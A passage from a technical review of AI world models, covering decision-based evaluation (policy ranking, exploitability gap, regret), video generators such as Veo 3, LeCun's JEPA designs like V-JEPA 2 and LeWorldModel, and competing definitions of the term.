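| 7 | Better decisions | The robot breaks fewer mugs because it uses the model |

Physics-IQ combines levels 1 and 3. The Veo study is at level 6 and World-in-World is at level 7. Yu and colleagues consider the first four levels useful for finding faults and sufficient for a model that only has to make videos. They consider level 4 the first real test of a model that has to help an agent, because it is the first level that depends on what would happen under a different action.

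A model's ability to predict how different actions change the outcome is often called action fidelity. The test starts twice from the same situation, with a different action each time. The difference between the two predicted outcomes should match the difference between the two real ones. For example, if one push moves a mug 10 centimetres to the left and another moves it 10 centimetres to the right, the real outcomes are 20 centimetres apart. A model that ignores the pushes and always shows the mug sliding left, because that is what usually happens in its training videos, gives a difference of zero, even if each video looks perfect.

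At level 6, a simple measure is the share of pairs of policies that the model puts in the right order. A pair counts as right if

(predicted success of A − predicted success of B) × (real success of A − real success of B) > 0

For policies that have trained or planned inside the model, Yu and colleagues add an exploitability gap:

gap = reward the model predicts for the policy − reward the policy earns in reality

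In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiments, this gap was 1,893 steps at the lowest temperature and −174 at a temperature of 1.15, where the model slightly underestimated the agent's real score. Optimising a policy against a model with a large positive gap is dangerous, even if the model predicts ordinary play well.

Yu and colleagues also advise against averaging the eight levels into one score, since beautiful video could then make up for a failure to respond to actions. If a single number is necessary, they suggest giving a model zero unless it passes levels 4, 5 and 6.

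### How the better-looking model can choose the worse policy

Suppose a team has two policies for lifting wet mugs. The careful policy grips slowly and firmly, and succeeds in 80% of real attempts. The quick policy snatches at the mug and succeeds in 50%. The team can compare the policies in two video models, one that makes sharp video and one that makes blurred video.

The model that makes sharp videos learned mostly from recordings of successful grasps. In its videos, a gripper that closes on a mug nearly always lifts it. The main cause of failure is running out of time, which happens more often to the careful policy. The model that makes blurred videos doesn't show the pattern on the mugs, but it also learned from failed grasps, so in its videos mugs slip when the grip is poor.

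| | Careful policy | Quick policy | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 80% | 50% | |
| Predicted by the sharp model | 85% | 95% | Quick |
| Predicted by the blurred model | 70% | 45% | Careful |

The product in the ranking test is (0.85 − 0.95) × (0.80 − 0.50) = −0.03 for the sharp model, which ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and (0.70 − 0.45) × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.075 for the blurred model, which ranks them correctly. A team that trusted the sharp model would choose the quick policy, expecting it to succeed in 95% of attempts, and it would succeed in 50%.

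A physics test might not catch the fault. A wet mug can stay in a gripper, so each success the sharp model generates is physically possible. The model is wrong only about how often the mug stays there and how that depends on the grip. A test against recordings might miss it too, if the recordings also show mostly successful grasps.

The ranking test also has a weakness, because it counts every mistake equally. Misranking two policies that succeed 51% and 50% of the time hardly matters, but the sharp model's mistake means choosing a policy that succeeds 30 percentage points less often. Yu and colleagues therefore also propose measuring this loss in success rate, which they call regret.

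Yu and colleagues answer several objections to judging models by decisions. They agree that this standard shouldn't apply to world models that aren't meant for control. Visual quality may also correlate with usefulness in some fields. They accept it as a substitute where someone has shown that it does, but after World-in-World nobody can assume this. To the objection that only final success matters, they reply that it is enough for choosing between finished systems but doesn't show whether the world model, the reward or the planner was responsible for it.

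The practical objection is harder to answer. Comparing two actions from the same situation requires recreating it, which is much harder in a real kitchen than in a program. Yu and colleagues suggest using carefully reset tabletop scenes, matched stretches of recordings and simulated copies of real scenes, all of which they admit are approximations.

### What video models can do without training for it

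The older learned models were narrow. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the most striking evidence that large video generators can be broader. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then examined the resulting eight-second video. Using 18,384 videos, they covered 62 tasks informally and took closer measurements on seven. Nobody had trained Veo 3 for the tasks, which included outlining objects, removing things from a pile in a sensible order and showing how hands would handle an object.

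In one test, a red circle had to move through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On five-by-five grids, Veo 3 found a correct path within ten attempts for 78% of the mazes. Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier, did so for 14%. If such progress continued, some of the failures on physics tests might soon be out of date.

Solving a maze resembles planning, since the video has to show a sequence of moves that reaches the exit without crossing walls. But allowing ten attempts makes the test much easier, because a method that works one time in five succeeds at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A robot could use such a method if it generated ten videos before moving and could reliably recognise a correct one. A simple program can detect when a circle has crossed a wall, but it is much harder to detect that a grip shown in a generated video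 would fail in reality.

The video model also may not have solved every task by itself. Google's system uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check, they gave several tasks as images to a language model alone, and it could not reliably solve the mazes. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 to 64 percentage points on a single attempt.

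The study used no real robots, and its instructions gave goals instead of exact movements. It is therefore strong evidence that Veo 3 has learned things that apply to many different tasks, but weaker evidence that it can predict the result of a particular action. A system like DreamZero, which copies what a skilled operator would do, could benefit from that general knowledge even without the ability to predict the results of particular actions.

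Comparisons between larger and smaller models support OpenAI's bet on scale more directly. On the corrected physics benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 scored 32.2 and the 5-billion-parameter version scored 27.7. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scored 42.7, and the smaller Cosmos3-Nano scored 37.3. These gains of 4.5 and 5.4 points are modest compared with the 22.8 points that K2V added with a language model. The versions may also differ in ways other than size.

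The gains extend to robots. NVIDIA reports that a version of Cosmos 3 with further training was first in RoboArena, a ranking of robot policies, when the company wrote its technical report. So a policy built on a general world model was at least competitive with the best alternatives. As with DreamZero, though, the result doesn't show how much of the performance came from prediction and how much from the pretraining.

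## Predicting features instead of pixels: the dissent within the new field

A video generator such as Wan 2.2 has to produce every shadow and reflection in a scene, but a robot deciding whether to push a domino only needs to predict which dominoes will fall. Yann LeCun has argued since his 2022 position paper that a world model should leave out details that are irrelevant to such decisions. He accepts much of the new approach, including training on huge amounts of ordinary video, but he wants the model to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of a picture.

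### The case against pixels

LeCun starts from the claim that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the path of a moving object, which a model can often predict, with the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A model can't predict the grass because its position depends on gusts of wind that earlier frames don't show.

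Uncertainty causes less trouble in text because a language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that nobody can do this for every possible video frame because the calculation is intractable. Even for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible images has 29,593 digits.

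A model that can't represent all the possibilities may have to give a single prediction, and training on squared error makes that prediction an average. Suppose a white ball on top of a dark ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be white (1) in half the recordings and black (0) in the other half. The average squared error is 0.5 for a prediction of 0 or 1, but 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5, so the best prediction shows a faint ball on each side. In his 2026 lecture slides, LeCun illustrates the problem with blurred video predictions from a paper he co-wrote ten years earlier.

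Many details that a model could predict also make no difference to what an agent should do, and a network that has to reproduce them has less capacity for everything else. LeCun draws a comparison with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of every molecule. He concludes that a world model should find a representation that leaves out the unpredictable details and make its predictions in that representation.

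The bullets missing from Oh and colleagues' Atari predictions and the brick walls in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom images support the point about relevance.

The point about unpredictability is weaker than it was in 2016. A diffusion model samples one possible outcome at a time and doesn't have to compute a probability for every possible frame, so its video shows a ball rolling left or right, not a blur of both. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) wrote that generative architectures "DO NOT Work for Images and video". As a claim about making video, this was already wrong, since Sora, Veo 3 and Genie 3 are all generative.

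An agent still needs many sampled videos to estimate probabilities. If a grasp breaks the mug one time in ten, the agent needs 22 videos of that grasp for a 90% chance that at least one shows the mug breaking, and it must repeat this for every other grasp it is considering.

### Two encoders and a predictor

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain its parts. One encoder turns what the agent has observed, x, into a list of numbers, sₓ. A second encoder turns what came next, y, into another list, s_y. A predictor then tries to work out the second list from the first. With the agent's action a as an extra input, training reduces

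loss = distance between Pred(sₓ, a, z) and s_y

The variable z stands for anything that affects the outcome but is missing from x. In an example from LeCun's position paper, a car approaches a fork in the road and z records which branch it takes. Both lists can leave out the trees beside the road, because the system never turns the predicted list back into a picture.

Meta, where LeCun then worked, first tried the design on still images. Its system, I-JEPA, predicts the representation of one part of an image from the representations of other parts.

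The trouble is that the encoder produces its own targets. Training could therefore arrive at this solution:

Enc(any image) = 0

Pred(0, any action) = 0

The prediction always equals the target, so the loss is zero for every video, even though the model can't distinguish a whole mug from a broken one. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts the real next frame doesn't collapse, because training can't change the frame. MuZero doesn't predict images either, but it has fixed targets in the rewards and results of its games.

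Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse:

| Remedy | How it rules out a constant output | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | Pushes apart the representations of things that don't belong together | May need exponentially more mismatched examples as the representation grows |
| VICReg | Penalises numbers that barely vary from one example to the next, or that vary together | Adds terms that researchers have to balance |
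| Moving-average target | Takes the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the loss can't change directly | Has little theory to explain why it works |
| Frozen encoder | Uses an encoder from earlier training and never changes it | Can't recover what the earlier training left out |

VICReg shows the idea most directly. For each number in the representation, it measures the standard deviation across a batch of examples and adds a penalty:

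penalty = max(0, 1 − standard deviation)

Every number from a collapsed encoder has a standard deviation of 0 and gets the full penalty of 1. A standard deviation of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.6, and anything above 1 gets none. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by repeating one useful measurement in every position, so VICReg also penalises covariance, which is high when two numbers rise and fall together.

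An encoder that doesn't collapse can still lose information an agent needs, because the training favours information that is predictable. It may keep the pattern on a mug, which stays the same from frame to frame but rarely matters, and lose the movements of a toddler who may run in front of the robot, because they are hard to predict.

The variable z is meant to cover such cases, but the two systems described below don't have it and predict a single representation for each action. If a wet mug might either stay in the gripper or slip, that prediction can fall between the two outcomes, much like the faint ball on each side of the ridge. PlaNet's agent learned nothing without the random part of its latent state.

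### V-JEPA 2 on real arms

Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, with no record of anyone's actions. The model learns to predict representations of hidden parts of each clip. The encoder has up to a billion parameters, and a moving-average copy of it produces the target representations.

This stage teaches the model a lot about what people tend to do. In a test on kitchen videos, a small network trained on top of V-JEPA 2 made five guesses at a cook's next action one second before it began. Averaged across action types, the right action was among the five 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

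The second stage trains the model to predict the results of a robot's own actions, using less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm, about 1/16,000 as much video as the first stage. The team freezes the encoder and trains a new predictor with 300 million parameters. The predictor receives the current representation, the arm's position and the action, and learns to predict the representation a quarter of a second later. Each action is seven numbers that describe changes in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings include both failed and successful attempts, and the training uses no rewards or task labels.

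To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The robot searches for the action a that minimises

| Pred(current representation, arm position, a) − representation of the goal picture |

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The search is the same kind PlaNet used. In the comparison below, it samples 800 actions in each of ten rounds and restarts after every movement.

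Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model, and with an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator, which they had trained further on the same robot recordings. Only the second laboratory tested all three, with ten attempts at each task:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
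| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos took 4 minutes, even though Cosmos compared a tenth as many candidates in each round. Picking up an object and placing it takes up to 18 actions, which would require about 5 minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour with Cosmos.

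These are good results for a robot in a room it had never seen, but people did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The program switched between them on a fixed schedule. In this comparison, it searched only one action ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

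The comparison with Cosmos doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels, because the two systems also differed in size, training data and design. The team was also, as far as it knew, the first to use Cosmos to control a robot. V-JEPA 2's representation is larger than the image, with 360,448 numbers per frame compared with 196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Cosmos was slower partly because it uses diffusion, which needs repeated passes through the network to remove noise. DreamZero later ran a larger video generator far faster, although it used more powerful hardware and didn't compare alternative actions.

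### LeWorldModel, and where it loses

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller JEPA, with 15 million parameters, that trains on one GPU in a few hours. Its encoder reduces each 224-by-224-pixel image to 192 numbers, and its predictor takes the action as an input from the start. The model learns from recordings of simulated tasks, without rewards or internet video.

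The method's main contribution is a simpler protection against collapse. PLDM, an earlier system that also learned its encoder and predictor together, had seven terms in its loss and six weights to tune. LeWorldModel has two terms:

loss = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far the distribution of representations is from a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Checking this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so the program projects the points onto 1,024 random lines and compares their distribution along each line with a bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts every point in the same place, so the points don't form a bell curve along any line.

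On Push-T, a task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of attempts and PLDM in 78%. DINO-WM, which has a frozen encoder trained on about 124 million images, reached 92%. LeWorldModel was also the best of the three at moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target.

LeWorldModel did slightly worse than DINO-WM when a simulated arm had to move a cube in three dimensions. It also did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM on the simplest task, in which a dot has to go through a door into another room. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg caused the poor result on the simplest task, because it is designed to spread the representation over 192 dimensions when the dot's position needs only two. But they also found that the dot's position was as easy to recover from LeWorldModel's representation as from PLDM's, so the problem may be in the predictor or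 the planner.

LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. DINO-WM doesn't generate pictures either, so the speedup is evidence for compact representations but doesn't count against predicting pixels.

Maes and colleagues tested the effect of pixels more directly by adding a second training goal, rebuilding the image from the 192 numbers. Success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. This is the cleanest evidence here for LeCun's claim that reproducing the picture wastes capacity, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But it comes from one simple task, and the results with the added goal varied by about 8 points between training runs.

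### What pictures are good for

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* answers LeCun directly. The Shanghai researchers agree that exact reconstruction shouldn't be the final goal, and they regard most variation in lighting, texture and viewpoint as a nuisance. But they recommend reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed representation has failed to preserve. They think only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters for world models.

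Such a check found a weakness in LeWorldModel. After training the model, Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct images from its representation. In the cube task, the images had the right layout but often the wrong gripper angle. The researchers then estimated the angle directly from the representation, and the correlation between their estimates and the true angle was 0.21, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM. A robot that has to turn its gripper to take a mug by the handle could fail for this reason, and the low prediction error during training would not reveal the problem.

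This is a good argument for testing a model by having it generate images, but the model doesn't need to learn by generating them. Maes and colleagues' image-generating network had no influence on the model's representation.

Dreamer is a better counterexample to LeCun's position because its training included reconstruction, yet it learned to make a real robot walk and to find diamonds in Minecraft. It also avoided most of the computation that LeCun objects to, because it practised in latent states without generating images. Finding a diamond takes a long sequence of steps, whereas Maes and colleagues say their own planning is limited to short horizons.

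Dreamer's results rule out the strongest form of LeCun's claim, that learning to reproduce images prevents a model from being useful for control. They don't show that reconstruction helped. Unlike LeWorldModel, Dreamer also learned from rewards, and a version that didn't reconstruct images might have done better. Neither Assran's nor Maes's group compared its system with Dreamer.

Generated frames also have practical advantages because both people and other programs can look at them. In *World-Gymnast*, GPT-4o judged the robot's success from generated frames, which it couldn't have done from a list of 192 numbers. Ye and colleagues could trace most of DreamZero's failures by looking at the generated video.

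A company can also sell generated video before any robot uses it. Filmmakers pay for video and subscribers pay to explore Genie's worlds, while a model that predicts representations brings in no revenue until it helps someone make a decision. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to find business in fields where customers don't need images. One of his examples is a jet engine with more than a thousand sensors, whose operators need to predict the effects of changes they make.

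### The old purpose with the new data

In his 2026 slides, LeCun writes that world models should be action-conditioned predictors in an abstract space, not "video generation systems" or "world simulators". He judges a model by whether it helps to choose an action, which puts him closer to the researchers of 1990 than to OpenAI's Sora team.

In his slides, he also recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in most cases and using the model to search for actions, as control engineers have done since the 1960s. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result, to correct the model or the cost estimates. V-JEPA 2 uses its model to search for actions, as Finn and Levine's robot and PlaNet did.

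V-JEPA 2's training data, however, belong to the newer tradition. PlaNet learned from its own attempts at each task, while V-JEPA 2 learned first from a million hours of videos made by people. Like Sora's training, this first stage doesn't use actions, and V-JEPA 2 becomes a learned dynamics model only in the second stage.

LeCun's requirement that predictions be abstract was never part of the older meaning of "world model". Finn and Levine's robot predicted pixels and used those predictions to choose its pushes, so its predictor was a world model in the sense Sutton and Schmidhuber used.

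## What counts as a world model now: rival definitions and how the label spread

LeCun used "world model" more narrowly than Sutton and Schmidhuber had, requiring predictions to be abstract, while others broadened the term. By the summer of 2026, at least four detailed definitions were in circulation, and they differ on whether some of the best-known systems count as world models.

### Four definitions

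The definition closest to the older meaning comes from robotics. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes a world model as "a predictive model of agent-environment dynamics" and gives a formula:

p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₙ | xₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁, l)

Here x is the state, a is the robot's movement at each step, n is the number of steps ahead and l is a written instruction. The state can be a camera image, a latent state or a set of symbols. The survey counts instructions as actions, so "wipe the table" is an action, like a change in joint angles. Its definition also requires the predictions to support something a policy needs, such as planning, practice or testing, so generating plausible video isn't enough for a model to qualify.

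World Labs, whose co-founder Fei-Fei Li wrote its June 2026 essay, defines world models by what they output. Li starts from the loop between agent and environment and sorts systems by the part of the loop they produce:

- A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for people to look at.
- A simulator outputs the state of the world, in a form that people and programs can both compute with.
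- A planner takes an observation and a goal, and outputs an action.

Li classes vision-language-action models as planners, which makes them world models under Li's definition. In reinforcement learning, such a model is a policy, the part of the agent that a world model is supposed to help.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from July 2026, defines a world model as "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world", built with finite computing resources. It argues that nobody can reproduce the physical world in full, so a model has to discard most of the detail and keep what determines how things change. It also requires a world model to be able to handle data from every sense. Taken strictly, that would exclude MuZero and Dreamer, which the paper lists as examples. A later passage, meant to avoid "terminological dilution",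 is easier to apply. It reserves the name for systems that keep an internal state, model how that state changes and make testable predictions, and it requires them to model the effects of actions only "where relevant".

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the goal of a world model is "simulating all actionable possibilities of the real world for purposeful reasoning and acting". Its formula is the familiar one from reinforcement learning without the reward, s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a), but it is meant to cover much more, including bodily sensations, other people's intentions and even the evolution of species. In one example, a person who sees a stranger crying imagines that the stranger might be grateful for help, or that helping might be tiring, and then decides whether to offer it. In a machine, the agent would propose the actions, the world model would predict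 what follows, and a separate critic would score the results against a goal.

### Six cases

Applying all four definitions to the same systems shows where they differ. The six cases below include MuZero, Genie 3, a text-to-video model such as Sora, a hand-written physics engine, and a language model that keeps track of a board game internally. The language model case reflects a separate use of the term.

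The sixth case, the Kalman filter, is a standard engineering method for tracking something through noisy measurements. In the heated room where x′ = 0.9x + 2u, suppose that the filter's current estimate is 10 degrees above the outside air and the heater is at half power. The filter predicts 0.9 × 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 10 degrees for the next step. If the thermometer then gives 11, the filter combines the two:

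new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K depends on how reliable the prediction and the thermometer are. If they are equally reliable, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 10.5 degrees. The method is a special case of the belief update used in reinforcement learning, with the belief represented as a bell curve instead of a list of probabilities.

| Case | *World Model for Robot Learning* | World Labs | *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* | Xing and colleagues |
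|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Yes, if a robot's controller uses it | Simulator, at a stretch | Yes, for one small system | Fits the formula, but far too narrow |
| Hand-written physics engine | Yes, if a robot plans or practises in it | Simulator | Yes, although nobody trained it | Yes, but a trivial one |
| MuZero | Fits the formula, but controls no robot | Planner | Yes | Yes, within its games |
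| Text-to-video model | Not by itself | Renderer | Yes, with a reservation | No |
| Genie 3 | Yes, if an agent practises in it | Renderer | Yes | Yes, but limited |
| Language model with an internal board state | No | None of the three | Doubtful | Not by itself |

Some of these verdicts come from the people who wrote the definitions. Li classifies text-to-video models and Genie 3 as renderers. Xing and colleagues exclude Sora and Google's Veo because their videos follow a fixed course and don't allow for alternative actions. The Shanghai researchers include Sora, Genie 3 and MuZero among their examples. The other verdicts are inferences from a definition's wording about cases its source mentions only in passing or not at all, and several are open to argument.

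The definitions disagree most about text-to-video models. Only Li's accepts them without conditions, yet Li also writes that renderers can't be trusted to design a building or train a robot. Li and the critics therefore largely agree about what these models can do, but not about what to call them. The Shanghai paper includes Sora in its chart of world models but says that not all video generators of this kind are world models "in the strict decision-centric sense".

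Under the robotics definition, whether a system is a world model depends on how it is used. The same video generator could be a world model in a robotics laboratory and an ordinary video generator in a film studio, so nobody can tell whether it is a world model by examining the system alone.

The physics engine meets all four definitions because none of them requires a model to learn from data. Xing and colleagues even call the known rules of Go, which AlphaGo used to search for moves, a "trivial" world model. The new definitions are broader in this respect than the usual one in reinforcement learning.

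The Shanghai definition covers only the physical world, but the examples given for it include MuZero, which plays chess, and the rules of chess are not a physical process. The table's verdict on Genie 3 is based on what Xing and colleagues wrote about Genie 2, because *Critiques of World Models* came out a month before Genie 3. They counted Genie 2 as a world model for games but considered its controls restrictive and its scenes of a minute or two far too short, since people often play for hours.

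### A board inside a language model

Researchers who study the internals of language models use "world model" to mean a network's internal record of the situation its input describes. No engineer deliberately builds this record, but a network may develop one while learning only to continue sequences. The best-known example is a network trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The network receives no picture of the board, but researchers found a fairly simple way to recover the board from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

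Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turned this idea into a definition. A network contains a world model if

φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

For Othello, W is the actual game and α turns it into the list of moves. The network's early layers, f₁, turn that list into activations, and g recovers the board from those activations. On the left side of the formula, φ gives the board as a person would describe it. The formula therefore requires the board recovered from the network to match the real one, at least approximately.

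The function g has to be simple, typically a weighted sum of the activations, because a complicated g could compute the board from a stored list of moves, which would show nothing about the network. Under the definition, a world model is also learned only if an equally simple function can't extract it directly from the input. Finding the board inside a network that had received a photograph of it would therefore prove little. A list of Othello moves is a better test because later moves can flip a disc many times, and a weighted sum of the moves can't keep track of those flips. To check whether the network uses its internal board, researchers can alter the relevant activations and see whether its predictions change to match.

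In reinforcement learning terms, this kind of world model represents the state without the transitions, so it doesn't have to predict what actions do. It is much like the list of facts in STRIPS, except that the network builds its own representation instead of having people write it. The definition also covers cases far from robotics. One network, trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Kenneth Li and colleagues count this as a world model of the reviewer's state of mind.

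They also note that the networks in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* and in Genie don't necessarily contain a world model in this sense. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table without containing anything they would call a model of the game. So a system can meet the reinforcement learning definition without meeting this one, or the reverse.

The Othello network comes closer to a dynamics model than the definition requires. A program can add a possible move to the list of moves and read out the board that would result, and it could compare moves this way. That is why the verdict on the network under Xing and colleagues' definition is "not by itself".

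*AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who defines world models as lasting, updatable internal representations of particular things and their properties, similar to those in a physics engine. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether neural networks learn world models and says the term "lacks a precise definition".

### How the label spread

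Yue and colleagues' count of mentions remains the clearest published measure of the term's growth. The term has also spread across fields. *Agentic World Modeling*, which draws on more than 400 works, lists earlier surveys of world models for robots, driving, and 3D and 4D scenes. It warns that progress under one meaning may not be comparable with progress under another, because a vision researcher might judge a model by its images and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves an agent's performance.

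ICLR, a major machine learning conference, held its first workshop on world models in 2025, with more than 1,500 participants, according to ICLR's *The 2nd Workshop on World Models*. The organisers of the second workshop, held in Rio in April 2026, wrote that the notion had undergone "conceptual clarification" over the previous two years (ICLR). Three months later, the Shanghai researchers wrote that there was still no consensus on what a world model is.

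Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, held its own workshop from 4 to 6 February 2026. Mila's announcement, *World Modeling Workshop*, says that researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics, generative modelling and language models often worked in isolation, and that the organisers hoped to establish "a shared vocabulary". About 158 researchers attended in person, according to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). The workshop accepted 50 papers, seven of them for talks, according to *Mila World Modeling Workshop* by Lambda, its sponsor.

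The speakers on the first day used "world model" in different senses. Schmidhuber described a predictor that a controller uses to plan, and LeCun argued for prediction in an abstract space. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of Mila, proposed a world model with no goals, which would estimate how likely different explanations of the data are. Shuran Song, a roboticist, presented video models as environments where robots can practice. In the panel discussion, Song said the equation already defined a world model as a prediction of future observations from past observations and actions. The open question for Song was what to observe. A robot needs camera frames, while a program that writes software might need the state of the code.

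The older meaning of "world model" now appears in workshops on narrower subjects. In *Workshop on World Models Meet Active Sensing and Closed-Loop Planning*, at the computer vision conference CVPR, Chen, Yuille and colleagues wrote that generative world models "have mastered passive generation" and turned to models that help an agent observe and act. Another workshop, announced for Montreal in August 2026, is titled *Model-Based RL in the Era of Generative World Models*. The title separates generative world models from the model in model-based reinforcement learning, which is what "world model" meant when Sutton used it in 1990.

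The name also spread beyond robotics and video games. MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, invited papers for its first workshop on medical world models, including models of how individual patients' conditions develop. *Business World Model* (2026) applied the idea to companies, so that AI agents could try out scenarios before choosing what to do. This use is closer to Craik's original proposal than a text-to-video model is, although it doesn't model the physical world.

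Odyssey and World Labs classify models in ways that put their own products in the category each company values most. Jeff Hawke of Odyssey, which makes interactive video models, complained that people were overloading the term "world model" "frequently, and badly". *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)* (Hawke, 2026) reserves the term for models that learn how the world changes in response to actions, and names Odyssey's models and Genie as good examples. Hawke puts World Labs in a different category, "spatial intelligence", because its models learn how the world looks. About three months later, Li of World Labs classified Genie 3 as a renderer and described World Labs' Marble, which generates 3D scenes, as a first move into simulation, the category Li considers most consequential.

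Some definitions match their authors' commercial interests less closely. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) excludes text-to-video generation from the core tasks of world models, although researchers at Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, helped write it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*, the paper requires a world model to perceive its surroundings, interact with them and remember.

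### Did the concept widen, or did the name move?

On one reading, the concept widened, as it had before. In STRIPS, a world model was a list of facts, but by 1990 the term usually meant a network that predicted the effects of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's model compressed images, while MuZero's generated none. *World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, says that the term "has broadened" while keeping its core idea. Li makes a similar case by describing renderers, simulators and planners as parts of one loop.

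Practice in robotics supports this reading. *World Model for Robot Learning* requires predictions to be useful to a policy, but says it mainly studies video generators. Waymo and NVIDIA turned general video models into systems that take or produce actions. If researchers can turn one kind of system into the other with further training, it is reasonable to treat them as one family.

The best objection is that world models kept the same purpose through the earlier changes. From STRIPS to MuZero, programs used them to choose actions, but no agent used Sora that way. The "core idea" in Zidan and colleagues' survey also includes how the environment depends on an agent's actions. A text-to-video model leaves this out, unless a caption counts as an action.

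A long ancestry doesn't answer this objection, because almost any system that stores knowledge can be linked to older ideas. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) traces world models back to Marvin Minsky's frames, a way of organising facts about familiar situations. *Business World Model* cites a 1970 paper in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claim to prove that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Kenneth Li and colleagues think the theorem is of little use for neural networks because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

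On the other reading, the name was applied to a different kind of model, which borrowed credibility from the older work. Runway's 2023 definition left out the agent's actions, and OpenAI cited Ha and Schmidhuber's paper as research on video generation without mentioning its controller. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) calls the resulting mistake "visual conflation", the assumption that a model which makes realistic video must understand physics and causes. That assumption is unsafe because visual quality and usefulness matched poorly in tests such as World-in-World.

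The computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned about this kind of naming in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He criticized the "wishful mnemonic", which Paine (2009), discussing the paper in an article of the same title, explains as a name for what a programmer would like a program to do instead of what it does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what they have yet to show, and may mislead themselves most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied the warning to later AI, including benchmarks named after skills they measure only in part.

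The same exercise works for world models. If Dreamer's predictor had been called G0034, the evidence for it would be just as strong, because a robot that practised inside it learned to walk. If Sora had been called G0034, the evidence in OpenAI's 2024 report would be impressive videos, some signs of consistent 3D scenes and a list of physical errors. That is good evidence that scaling improves video, but much weaker evidence that Sora is a simulator an agent could use.

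McDermott's warning applies to the older researchers too. Schmidhuber's 1990 system had "pain" units and "curiosity", and Ha and Schmidhuber called their Doom model a dream. Even "world model" was a generous name for a table of squares in a maze. But the older researchers usually tested whether an agent did better with the model, so readers could check the name against results.

Video generators probably brought the older work on world models more attention than they took from it, which is a good reply to the claim that the newer systems borrowed credibility. World models had little public prestige before then, and Zidan and colleagues describe them as having been a niche topic within model-based reinforcement learning. The name is also used for systems that accept actions, including Genie 3, the Waymo World Model and Dreamer 4, and several definitions published since 2025 require a world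 model to accept them. A talk at the Embedded Vision Summit in May 2026 was advertised as explaining how to build "a true world model, rather than a video generator" (Embedded Vision Summit).

Credibility may still have passed from one group to the other in less obvious ways. Zidan and colleagues' survey lists PlaNet, Dreamer, MuZero, Sora, Cosmos and Genie together as milestones. A reader could easily assume that the evidence for MuZero, which beat strong game-playing programs, also supports Sora. However, the list alone doesn't show that any readers made this assumption.

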